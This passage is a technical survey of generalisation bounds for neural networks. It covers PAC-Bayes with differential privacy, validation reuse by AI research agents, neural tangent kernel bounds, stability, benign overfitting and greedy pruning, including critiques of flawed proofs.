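Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, respond to this criticism by learning the prior from the same examples that enter the bound and charging for the dependence. The charge $I$, called the *approximate max-information*, is the $I_\infty$ of the bounds over training paths with a small allowance $\beta$: the dependence can raise an event's probability from $p$ to at most $e^Ip+\beta$. To keep the total failure probability at $\delta$, take $\beta=\delta/2$ and apply the PAC-Bayes bound with failure probability $\frac{\delta}{2}e^{-I}$. The result is

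$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+I+\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

*Differential privacy* limits $I$. In its strictest form, it requires that replacing one training example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor $e^\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, the limit on $I$ is roughly $n\epsilon^2/8$, plus a term of order $\epsilon\sqrt n$. The limit on $I/n$ therefore does not shrink to zero as $n$ grows unless $\epsilon$ also falls. Lampert and colleagues use a weaker form of privacy, which they achieve by limiting each example's influence on a training step and adding noise.

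On MNIST, with 1.2 million weights, their bound on the error was 23.3%, compared with 32.5% for a prior chosen without the data. On CIFAR10, with 13 million weights, their bound was 75.7%, and the data-independent prior gave a vacuous bound. The noise makes learning much harder, and the randomised CIFAR10 networks got 64.8% of their *training* examples wrong. The bound therefore allows only a modest gap between training and test error, but the networks perform poorly on both. This approach meets the objection about held-out data but considerably reduces accuracy, whereas Dziugaite and Roy avoided the objection by choosing the centre of their prior using only the random initial weights.

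### An unsound certificate of 9%

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports certificates of about 9% for MNIST networks with about 1% test error, without holding out data. The paper places the prior on possible data distributions instead of on weights. Training maps each data distribution to a network, so it also turns the prior and posterior into distributions over networks. Applying the same map to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between the distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the original prior and posterior.

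The argument is correct up to this point, but the next step fails. To get a number, Vashishtha divides the inputs into 256 cells and calculates the divergence from the cell probabilities alone. Grouping inputs into cells is a form of processing, so this gives a *lower* limit on the full divergence, where the proof needs an upper one. The full divergence is infinite for the spread-out prior in the paper, because that prior gives any particular training image probability zero while the posterior gives it positive probability.

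Every MNIST certificate in the paper equals the training error plus 8.7 percentage points, for networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights. The 8.7 points depend on the number of images in each cell, not on their labels, so a network that memorised random labels would have a certificate of about 9% although its test error would be about 90%.

### Reusing a validation set

Description length also helps explain why researchers can reuse a validation set many times without badly overfitting to it. When each experiment depends on the last result, the candidate networks are not fixed in advance. But we can still count the networks that the whole search could produce and use that count in the finite-class bound.

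Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test this with AI research agents. An "explorer" agent trains models and checks them on a validation set. Another agent then summarises the best strategy in a short prompt, and a fresh "reproducer" agent gets only this prompt and the training data. If the prompt has at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, and the validation set has $n$ examples, the reproducer's validation and true errors differ by at most

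$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln V+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of weights in the trained model doesn't matter, because only the prompt carries information from the validation set.

The experiment covered 41 points at which the explorer had improved its best result, across eight tasks including image classification and language modelling. With 32-token prompts, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's performance, or beat it, at 38 of these points. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, allowing a difference of about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence for 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 5,000 validation examples. It covers only the reproducer's model.

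A second experiment gives a guarantee for the explorer itself. The explorer learns only whether each new model beats the best so far, not its score. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to a seventh improvement, and the allowed difference is 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples. If the explorer saw the exact number of errors each time, the allowed difference under the same counting argument would be about 21 points. In the experiments, the explorer found models at least as good with one-bit answers as with full scores.

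Bertran and colleagues also gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on separate held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

The argument assumes that the agents get information about the validation set only through the prompt or the one-bit answers. If their language model was trained on some of the validation examples, a short prompt could let them use much more information than the bound counts. Bertran and colleagues found small differences between validation and held-out performance in ordinary use, but they note that a more direct check would need data collected after the language model was trained.

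## Test-error guarantees for networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent brings the training loss of a very wide network to zero for almost any labels, and networks that stay close to their initial weights have limited capacity. To turn these two facts into a bound on test error, we need to know how far the weights must move to fit a particular set of labels. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) calculates this distance from the training data alone.

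### The neural tangent kernel

They use the network from Du and colleagues' theorem, with fixed output weights $a_j/\sqrt N=\pm1/\sqrt N$ and inputs of length 1, but start with smaller input weights.

Suppose training changes the input weights by a small amount $\Delta$, written as one long vector. The output then changes almost linearly:

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\langle\varphi(x),\Delta\rangle.$$

Here $f_0$ is the initial network and $\varphi(x)$ is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. Neuron $j$ contributes the vector $a_jx/\sqrt N$ to $\varphi(x)$ if it is switched on for $x$, and zeros otherwise. The initial weights determine these features, which stay fixed during training.

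The *neural tangent kernel* is the inner product of the features of two inputs. For this network, when $N$ is large,

$$\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x')\rangle\approx\frac{t\,(\pi-\arccos t)}{2\pi},\qquad t=\langle x,x'\rangle.$$

It is $\tfrac12$ for two identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its values on all pairs of training inputs form the matrix $H^\infty$ from the theorem of Du and colleagues, written $H$ from here on. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $H$ and $v_1,\dots,v_n$ the corresponding unit eigenvectors.

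### Which labels are easy to fit

Let $u_t$ be the vector of predictions on the training inputs after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. The initial predictions are close to zero, and each step multiplies the remaining error by $I-\eta H$, so

$$y-u_t\approx(I-\eta H)^t\,y=\sum_{i=1}^n(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\,\langle v_i,y\rangle\,v_i.$$

The unfitted part of the labels along $v_i$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda_i$ per step. Du and colleagues used only the smallest eigenvalue, which gives the same slow rate for all labels. Using all the eigenvalues shows that gradient descent quickly fits labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

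The distance moved follows from the same formula. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with columns $\varphi(x_1),\dots,\varphi(x_n)$, so that $\Phi^\top\Phi\approx H$. Step $t$ moves the weights by $\eta\,\Phi(y-u_t)$, and summing over all steps gives

$$\Delta=\eta\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Phi(I-\eta H)^t\,y=\Phi H^{-1}y,\qquad \|\Delta\|^2=y^\top H^{-1}y=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\langle v_i,y\rangle^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

In the linear approximation, gradient descent fits the labels exactly with the smallest possible change to the weights. Labels along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix that has a small eigenvalue take many steps to fit and require a large change to the weights.

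### Two examples with easy and hard labels

Take two training inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, so $t=\tfrac12$. The kernel formula gives

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/6\\1/6&1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac23$, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac13$. So $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is $2/(2/3)=3$ if both labels are $+1$, and $2/(1/3)=6$ if the labels are $+1$ and $-1$.

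The difference is much larger when the inputs are close together. The table includes the same calculation for an angle of 6 degrees. The last column is the number of steps of size 1 needed to reduce the prediction error to at most 1% of its initial size.

| Angle | Labels | Eigenvalue | $y^\top H^{-1}y$ | Distance moved | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | same | 0.667 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 60° | opposite | 0.333 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 12 |
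| 6° | same | 0.981 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6° | opposite | 0.019 | 103.5 | 10.2 | 237 |

Gradient descent eventually fits all four labellings exactly. When two nearly identical inputs have opposite labels, it takes over 100 times as many steps as when they have the same label, and the weights move about seven times as far.

### From distance moved to test error

Consider all networks whose input weights are within distance $B$ of their initial values. In the linear approximation, only $\langle\varphi(x),\Delta\rangle$ varies between them, so their Rademacher complexity is

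$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_s\sup_{\|\Delta\|\le B}\sum_i s_i\langle\varphi(x_i),\Delta\rangle=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_s\Big\|\sum_i s_i\varphi(x_i)\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\frac n2}=\frac{B}{\sqrt{2n}}.$$

This is the same step as for a single neuron in the path-norm proof, with $\|\varphi(x_i)\|^2\approx\tfrac12$. The linear approximation ignores that some neurons switch on or off during training, but Arora and colleagues show that the resulting error vanishes as the width grows.

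Gradient descent ends up at distance $B\approx\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ with almost no training loss. The Rademacher bound doubles the complexity, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/(\lambda_0\delta))}{n}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_0>0$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. This holds for losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the output, and for the error rate when labels are $\pm1$. The width must exceed a large polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$, but does not otherwise affect the bound.

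The bound is vacuous for random labels, as it must be by the coin-flip argument. The average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ over random signs is $\sum_i1/\lambda_i$. Since the eigenvalues add up to $n/2$, this sum is at least $2n$, which corresponds to a bound of at least 2 for any number of examples.

For some functions, the bound shrinks as $n$ grows. If $y=\alpha\langle\beta,x\rangle^p$, where $p$ is 1 or an even number, then $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is at most $3p\,|\alpha|\,\|\beta\|^p$ for any $n$. With $y=\langle\beta,x\rangle$, $\|\beta\|=1$ and 10,000 examples, the main term is at most about 0.042. Sums of such functions are also learnable, and the limit for a sum is the sum of the limits for its terms.

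Odd powers above 1 are missing because this network has no constants $b_j$. Since $\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)=t$, the difference $f(x)-f(-x)$ is always linear in $x$. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere and the target is the product of the first three coordinates. This target changes sign when $x$ does and is uncorrelated with every linear function. The network reaches zero training loss, but its expected squared loss on new data is at least that of always predicting 0, however many training examples there are. Adding a constant input removes this restriction.

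### True and random labels on images

Arora and colleagues calculated $H$ for 10,000 training images from two classes of MNIST, and did the same for CIFAR10. The true labels lay largely along the eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster, which explains why Zhang and colleagues found random labels slower to fit. Gradient descent was slowest on artificial labels chosen along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

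They also replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The main term of the bound rose with this share and closely followed the trend in test error. The networks had 10,000 neurons, far fewer than the theorem requires, so the theorem does not guarantee a bound on their test error.

The bound is also loose when labels are noisy. If each label has a 10% chance of being replaced by a coin flip, the noise alone adds at least $0.38n$ to the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$. The bound is then about 0.87 or more for any $n$, although the noise flips only 5% of labels on average. This happens because the bound depends on how far the weights move during training, which includes the distance needed to fit the noise, whether or not fitting it harms predictions on new inputs.

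### Other assumptions about the data

Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, assume that the inputs form tight clusters. Each class consists of up to $q$ clusters, such as different ways of writing the digit 1. Clusters from different classes are at least $s$ apart, and no cluster is wider than $s/(8q)$. The classes need not be linearly separable. Under these assumptions, a two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD reaches test error $\varepsilon$ with a width and number of examples that are polynomial in $q$, $1/s$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of classes, and do not depend on the input dimension.

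Their theorem also shows how a training-loss guarantee can look like a test-error guarantee. If each training example is its own group, the assumption holds for any labels, as long as the inputs are distinct. But the theorem's "new" examples then come from the training set. For the theorem to cover unseen images, the groups must be tight. With 100 groups per class, no two images in a group may be further apart than 1/800 of the gap between classes.

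*Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) makes no assumption about the distribution of the inputs, except that they are normalised to a fixed length. Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the test loss of the best network in a class of smaller networks with smooth activations. A sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent on enough examples has a test loss, averaged over the training steps, of at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$. The required width is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and in the complexity of the smaller network. The required number of examples is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ and grows only logarithmically with the width.

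With coin-flip labels, $\mathrm{OPT}$ is no better than guessing, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. It also describes how the required number of examples scales more than how many are needed in practice. That number depends on the square of a constant, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest could be 10,000.

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) covers networks with any number of layers. Training uses each example exactly once, so the loss on an example, measured just before the network trains on it, is an unbiased estimate of that network's test loss. The average of these losses over the pass therefore estimates the average test loss of the networks produced during training, and the final result is one of these networks picked at random.

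To show that this average is low, Cao and Gu compare the network with linear models in its gradient features. For a size limit $\rho$ on the linear model's weights, the expected test error is at most

$$4\times(\text{lowest training loss of a linear model of size }\rho)+O\left(\frac{L\rho+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The loss here is $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. The linear model must bring it below 0.25 for the bound to be informative, whereas a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of about 0.69. The bound is of order $L\sqrt{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y/n}$, where $\Theta$ is the kernel matrix of the deep network. The width must be of order $n^7$, which is about $10^{33}$ neurons per layer for 50,000 examples. Under their margin assumption, Ji and Telgarsky need a width that grows only as a power of $\ln n$.

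### Algorithmic stability

We can also bound the generalisation gap by proving that training is stable, which the newest bounds over training paths assume. If we replace example $i$ in the training set with a fresh one and train again, the second network has not seen example $i$, so its loss on that example has the same average as the test loss. The expected gap therefore equals the average increase in the loss on an example when we replace that example before training.

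For gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, we can bound the rise directly. The two training runs differ only in one example, which contributes a share $1/n$ of each gradient. If the gradient for each example has length at most $G$, one step pushes the runs apart by at most $2\eta G/n$, and convexity prevents any existing distance from growing. After $T$ steps the loss on any example differs by at most

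$$\frac{2G^2\,\eta T}{n}.$$

This limit grows with training time, and Arora and colleagues point out that stability bounds become vacuous after many passes through the data. The bounds are more useful with early stopping. If the excess training loss falls as $1/(\eta T)$, stopping when $\eta T\approx\sqrt n$ makes both that loss and the stability limit of order $1/\sqrt n$.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, but it is nearly convex close to the initial weights when the network is very wide. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) list several test-error guarantees that use this near-convexity in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, including a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for two-layer networks. All of these guarantees assume smooth activations, so they do not cover ReLU networks.

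### Optimal rates for deep ReLU networks

Zhou and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to study deep ReLU networks trained on the squared loss with noisy labels. They bound the *excess* test loss, which is the test loss minus that of the best possible predictor $f^*$. Their two main assumptions concern the eigenvalues $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ of the kernel over the whole input distribution.

The first assumption limits the number of directions in which the kernel has sizeable eigenvalues, through an exponent $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It holds, for example, if $\mu_j$ falls at least as fast as $j^{-1/\gamma}$, and it always holds for $\gamma=1$. The second concerns the target. Write $c_j$ for the component of $f^*$ along the $j$-th eigenfunction. For some $\beta>0$,

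$$\sum_j\frac{c_j^2}{\mu_j^{2\beta}}$$

must be finite. A larger $\beta$ means a smoother target. For $\beta=\tfrac12$, this sum is the counterpart of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ for the whole distribution.

If $2\beta+\gamma>1$, gradient descent with a constant step size reaches an excess test loss of order

$$n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+\gamma}}$$

after about $n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ steps, up to a factor of $\ln^4(n/\delta)$. The rate is *minimax-optimal*, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for every target that satisfies the assumptions. Stochastic gradient descent achieves the same rate.

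The proof first shows that a wide network trained by gradient descent stays close to a linear model in the kernel's features trained the same way. For the linear model, the error from fitting noise grows as $(\eta T)^\gamma/n$, while the error from underfitting the target falls as $(\eta T)^{-2\beta}$. The two are equal when $\eta T=n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$. Training stops at this point, before the network fits the noise, and the result does not rely on a low training loss.

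Earlier work proved this rate for two-layer networks with smooth activations. Zhou and colleagues extend it to deep networks and to ReLU activations, with a width polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $L$. They also drop the usual assumption that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above a fixed positive number, which tends to fail as the training set grows.

The conditions are still far from those met in practice. For $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$ and the width must grow at least as fast as $L^{14}n^{7.5}$. At 95% confidence, the theorem applies only to training sets with more than about $1.4\times10^{11}$ examples.

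The right stopping time also depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which nobody knows for real data. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2026) gives a rule that uses only the training data and an estimate of the noise level. The rule stops training when the training error is no larger than noise alone would produce. The average squared noise fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the rule smooths the errors first and checks several degrees of smoothing at once. It also chooses the width. For targets with $\beta\ge\tfrac12$, it achieves the optimal rate even when the smoothness is unknown.

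### What fixed features cost

Because features stay fixed in the neural tangent kernel regime, the optimal rates are those of kernel methods, and the theorems give no reason to prefer a neural network. In practice, neural networks do better than kernel methods. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite 96% accuracy on CIFAR10 for a ResNet, compared with 77% for the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network. In experiments by E and colleagues, a network learned a single ReLU neuron from far fewer examples than a method with fixed features did.

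*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) describes how features begin to change when $N$, $n$ and $d$ all grow in proportion. If its input weights stay at their random initial values, such a network learns only the linear part of the target. One gradient step on the input weights adds a single learned direction, and a second step can add more if the step sizes are large enough. For step sizes proportional to $N^{0.4}$, the paper's formula gives four directions.

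Reusing the same data for the second step also allows the network to find directions in a target with no linear part, which it cannot do in two steps on separate data. These results describe the weights after two steps and do not bound the test error of a fully trained network.

Some test-error guarantees hold outside the kernel regime. In Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem for three-layer networks, the weights move far enough to change which neurons are active, and the two hidden layers interact. The network can then learn products and compositions of smaller networks. But the training procedure adds noise, weight decay and an explicit penalty on the weights, so the theorem does not cover plain gradient descent.

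### Benign overfitting in a model of signal and noise

*Benign overfitting* means fitting the training labels perfectly, including any noise in them, and still predicting well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies when this happens in a network whose features change during training.

Each input consists of two patches of $d$ numbers, loosely modelled on an image in which only some parts show the object. One patch is the signal $y\mu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $\mu$ is a fixed vector. The other is Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$ in each direction perpendicular to $\mu$, so its length is about $\sigma_\xi\sqrt d$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

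$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt d}.$$

A two-layer network with activation $\max\{0,z\}^q$, where $q>2$, applies the same neurons to both patches. Gradient descent trains only the input weights. The network can fit the training labels by learning $\mu$ or by memorising the noise patch of each training example, but only learning $\mu$ works on new inputs.

Which of these happens depends on which is faster. Take a neuron with weights $w$, and let $a=\langle w,\mu\rangle$ and $b=\langle w,\xi_i\rangle$ measure how well it matches the signal and the noise in example $i$. Early in training, leaving out common constants, they grow as

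$$\frac{da}{dt}=\|\mu\|^2a^{q-1},\qquad\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{\sigma_\xi^2d}{n}\,b^{q-1}.$$

Every example pushes the neuron towards the signal, but only example $i$ pushes it towards $\xi_i$, hence the factor $1/n$. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\omega$, then $a$ starts at about $\omega\|\mu\|$ and $b$ at about $\omega\sigma_\xi\sqrt d$. Solving the equations, the time to grow to order 1 is proportional to $1/(\omega^{q-2}\|\mu\|^q)$ for the signal and $n/(\omega^{q-2}(\sigma_\xi\sqrt d)^q)$ for the noise. The second time divided by the first is

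$$n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q.$$

Whichever grows first fits the labels. The loss then becomes small, so the gradient no longer drives the other one to a comparable size.

Cao and colleagues prove two theorems, both of which guarantee that gradient descent reaches a training loss of at most $\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon>0$. The test loss is at most $6\varepsilon+e^{-n^2}$ if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is large enough, but stays above a positive constant if it is small enough. The two conditions differ only by logarithmic factors. With $q=3$, the change comes when the signal is about a tenth as long as the noise for 1,000 examples, and about a twentieth as long for 10,000.

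The architecture, the algorithm and the training-loss guarantee are the same on both sides of this threshold, and whether the network generalises depends only on the data. Later work applies the same model to pruned networks.

The first theorem covers a mild form of benign overfitting, because the labels contain no noise and the network hardly memorises anything. Cao and colleagues say that randomly flipping some labels would not change their main message. The network would then have to memorise the noise patches of the flipped examples, but this can be harmless in high dimensions because a memorised noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the noise in a new input, so its effect there is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

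The theorems therefore require very high-dimensional data. For $q=3$, the dimension $d$ must be at least of order $N^4n^4$, which is $10^{16}$ for ten neurons and 1,000 examples, whereas a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The theorems also use an unusual activation, although *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to the ordinary ReLU.

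Overfitting may rarely be benign in networks that generate data. A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise, and one that minimised its training loss exactly could only reproduce its training images. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that such models cannot overfit benignly in most practical settings.

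## What has been proved about the training loss of pruned subnetworks

Pruning changes a network's output, so a low training loss for the *dense network* (the full network before pruning) does not imply a low training loss for the subnetwork. For two-layer networks, however, one simple pruning method has its own training-loss guarantee.

### Greedy forward selection

Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, build the subnetwork up from nothing instead of cutting the dense network down. They write the dense network as an average of its neurons,

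$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi_j(x),\qquad \phi_j(x)=a_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),$$

and the subnetwork as the average of the neurons chosen so far. At each step, *greedy forward selection* tries all $N$ neurons and adds the one that gives the lowest training loss. It can choose the same neuron more than once, which has the effect of raising that neuron's output weight. After $k$ steps the subnetwork therefore has at most $k$ different neurons.

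Choosing the same neuron more than once can make a large difference to the training loss. Suppose there are two training examples with labels $(0,1)$, and two neurons output $(-0.5,1)$ and $(2,1)$ on them. Choosing the first neuron four times and the second once gives an average of $(0,1)$, which matches the labels. Ye and colleagues put these two neurons in a network of 43 and compare forward selection with *backward elimination*, which starts from the full network and deletes one neuron at a time. Backward elimination keeps each neuron at most once, and no such subset fits the labels exactly. Its squared error stays above 0.03, while forward selection can reach zero.

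### A proof of the 1/k rate

Let $z_j$ be the vector of neuron $j$'s outputs on the $n$ training examples and let $y$ be the vector of labels, both divided by $\sqrt n$. The training loss is half the mean squared error, so a subnetwork whose neurons have output vectors $z_j$ averaging to $u$ has loss $\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2$. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two $z_j$.

Assume first that the dense network fits the training data exactly, so the average of all the $z_j$ is $y$. Let $r_k$ be the sum of $z-y$ over the neurons chosen in the first $k$ steps. The loss after $k$ steps is then

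$$\hat R_k=\frac{\|r_k\|^2}{2k^2}.$$

Suppose we added a neuron at random instead of the best one. The average result over all $N$ neurons would be

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|r_k+z_j-y\|^2=\|r_k\|^2+2\Big\langle r_k,\;\frac1N\sum_j z_j-y\Big\rangle+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|z_j-y\|^2 .$$

The middle term is zero because the dense network fits exactly. The last term is at most $D^2$, because $y$ is an average of the $z_j$ and so lies within $D$ of each of them. The best neuron does at least as well as the average one, so each step raises $\|r_k\|^2$ by at most $D^2$. After $k$ steps $\|r_k\|^2\le kD^2$, and therefore

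$$\hat R_k\le\frac{D^2}{2k}.$$

For example, if every neuron's output lies between $-3$ and $3$, then $D\le6$ and the loss is at most 0.09 after 200 steps. With labels $\pm1$, the training error rate is at most twice this loss, or 18%.

The formula contains neither $n$ nor $N$, but $D$ has to grow with $n$ when the labels are random, so the formula does not imply that 200 neurons can fit an unlimited number of random labels. Fitting $n$ random labels takes a path norm of at least about $\sqrt n/2$. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, a ReLU neuron's typical output is smaller than its contribution to the path norm by a factor of about $\sqrt{2d}$. So $D^2$ must be at least of order $n/d$, and the bound is useful only when $k$ is at least of that order, which means the subnetwork has at least about as many weights as there are training examples.

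The proof makes no assumption about how the labels were generated, so it also applies when the dense network has memorised labels chosen by fair coin flips. In that case the subnetwork's training loss still falls as $1/k$, but its test error is one half.

### The faster rate and its condition

Ye and colleagues also prove a rate of $1/k^2$ under a stronger condition. For every vector within distance $\gamma$ of the label vector $y$, some weighted average of the neurons must fit that vector exactly. Geometrically, the set of all weighted averages of the $z_j$ must contain the ball of radius $\gamma$ around $y$.

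Because of this extra room, the greedy step can push back against the accumulated error. The ball contains the point $y-\gamma\,r_k/\|r_k\|$, which lies directly opposite $r_k$. This point is a weighted average of neurons, so at least one neuron goes as far in that direction, with $\langle r_k,z_j-y\rangle\le-\gamma\|r_k\|$. Adding the best neuron therefore gives

$$\|r_{k+1}\|^2\le\|r_k\|^2-2\gamma\|r_k\|+D^2 .$$

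Once $\|r_k\|$ exceeds $D^2/(2\gamma)$, the next step shrinks it. It follows that $\|r_k\|$ never exceeds this value, and

$$\hat R_k\le\frac{D^4}{8\gamma^2k^2}.$$

This beats the first bound only when $k>D^2/(4\gamma^2)$. With $D=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, that takes more than 2,500 steps.

The condition concerns the ability to fit the training set and does not involve new data. It even requires the neurons to be able to fit wrong labels. With 10,000 examples, flipping one label from $-1$ to $+1$ moves $y$ a distance of 0.02, so for $\gamma=0.02$ the neurons must be able to fit the training set with any single label flipped. Enclosing a ball in $n$ dimensions also takes at least $n+1$ neurons, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so the dense network must have more neurons than training examples.

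Ye and colleagues use *mean-field* theory, which describes training in the limit of infinitely many neurons, to show that trained networks can meet the condition. They assume that the infinite network's neurons satisfy a version of the condition, and prove that a large enough finite network then meets the condition with high probability. The proof does not give the required size, and it needs a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The same argument covers untrained random networks whose neurons satisfy the condition.

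The paper concludes that pruning a large network is provably better than directly training a small one with $k$ neurons, for which mean-field theory gives a loss of order $1/k$ plus a small constant. But this compares two upper bounds, and the bound for direct training does not rule out a loss that falls faster than $1/k$. In the paper's experiment on one artificial data set of 100 examples, the loss of subnetworks pruned from 1,000 neurons fell roughly as $1/k^2$, and that of directly trained networks as $1/k$. This is some evidence that direct training does no better than $1/k$, at least on that data set.

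### How much pre-training the dense network needs

The dense network in practice has a training loss above zero, which depends on how long someone trained it. Wolfe, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?*, ask how many training steps it needs before greedy forward selection gives a good subnetwork. Their Lemma 1 relates the two losses for any two-layer dense network:

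$$\hat R_k\le\frac1k\hat R_1+\frac{D^2}{2k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\hat R_{\text{dense}} .$$

The first two terms shrink as the subnetwork grows, but the last approaches the dense network's loss.

To bound $\hat R_{\text{dense}}$, they use the theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi on moderately wide networks. It requires smooth activations, more training examples than input dimensions ($n>d$), and $Nd>n^2$. Each step of stochastic gradient descent, using one example, then multiplies the limit on the expected loss by $1-c\,d/n^2$ for some constant $c$. Substituting this into Lemma 1 gives Theorem 2, which states that after $t$ training steps

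$$\mathbb E[\hat R_k]\le\frac1k\,\mathbb E[\hat R_1]+\frac{1}{2k}\,\mathbb E[D^2]+\frac{(k-1)\,\zeta}{2nk}\Big(1-c\frac{d}{n^2}\Big)^t S_0 .$$

Here $S_0$ is the initial squared error summed over the training set, and $\zeta$ is a constant. The convergence theorem bounds the loss only for a subset of training runs. To get an average over all runs, Wolfe and colleagues assume without proof that whether a run belongs to this subset is independent of its loss.

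Theorem 3 follows by asking when the last term is of order $1/k$. The subnetwork's training loss is guaranteed to be of order $1/k$ if

$$t\;\gtrsim\;\frac{-\log k}{\log\left(1-c\,d/n^2\right)} .$$

With less pre-training, the bound stops improving as more neurons are added.

All three results concern the training loss. Wolfe and colleagues state that their results "specifically focus upon training accuracy" and leave generalisation to future work, which they suggest might combine these results with existing generalisation bounds. They also measured test accuracy for deeper networks, which the theorems do not cover.

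### A gap in the proof of Lemma 1

The appendix derives Lemma 1 from a correct inequality for a single step,

$$\hat R_k\le\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\hat R_{k-1}+\frac1k\hat R_{\text{dense}}+\frac{D^2}{k^2}.$$

It then subtracts $\hat R_{\text{dense}}+D^2/k$ from both sides and applies the result repeatedly, as if the subtracted amount were the same at every step. But it is $D^2/k$ at step $k$ and $D^2/(k-1)$ at the step before, so the inequalities do not chain together. Multiplying the single-step inequality by $k$ and adding up the steps avoids the problem and gives

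$$\hat R_k\le\frac1k\hat R_1+\frac{k-1}{k}\hat R_{\text{dense}}+\frac{D^2}{k}\Big(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1k\Big).$$

The sum in brackets grows like $\log k$. For $k=200$ it is about 4.9, which makes the last term nearly ten times the $D^2/(2k)$ in Lemma 1. The printed proof therefore does not establish the lemma, though the lemma may still be true.

The same slip appears in Ye and colleagues' proof of their $1/k$ rate, and there the final inequality is false. This inequality bounds the excess loss after $k$ steps by $1/k$ times the excess loss of an empty network that always outputs 0. Suppose all the labels are 0 and the only neurons output $+1$ and $-1$. The empty network then has zero loss, so the inequality implies zero loss after every step, but the loss is positive after the first step, whichever neuron is chosen.

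Theorem 3 does not need the disputed rate. If the dense network's errors form the vector $e$, so that $\hat R_{\text{dense}}=\tfrac12\|e\|^2$, the averaging argument from the exact case gives

$$\|r_k\|^2\le\big(\|r_{k-1}\|+\|e\|\big)^2+D^2 .$$

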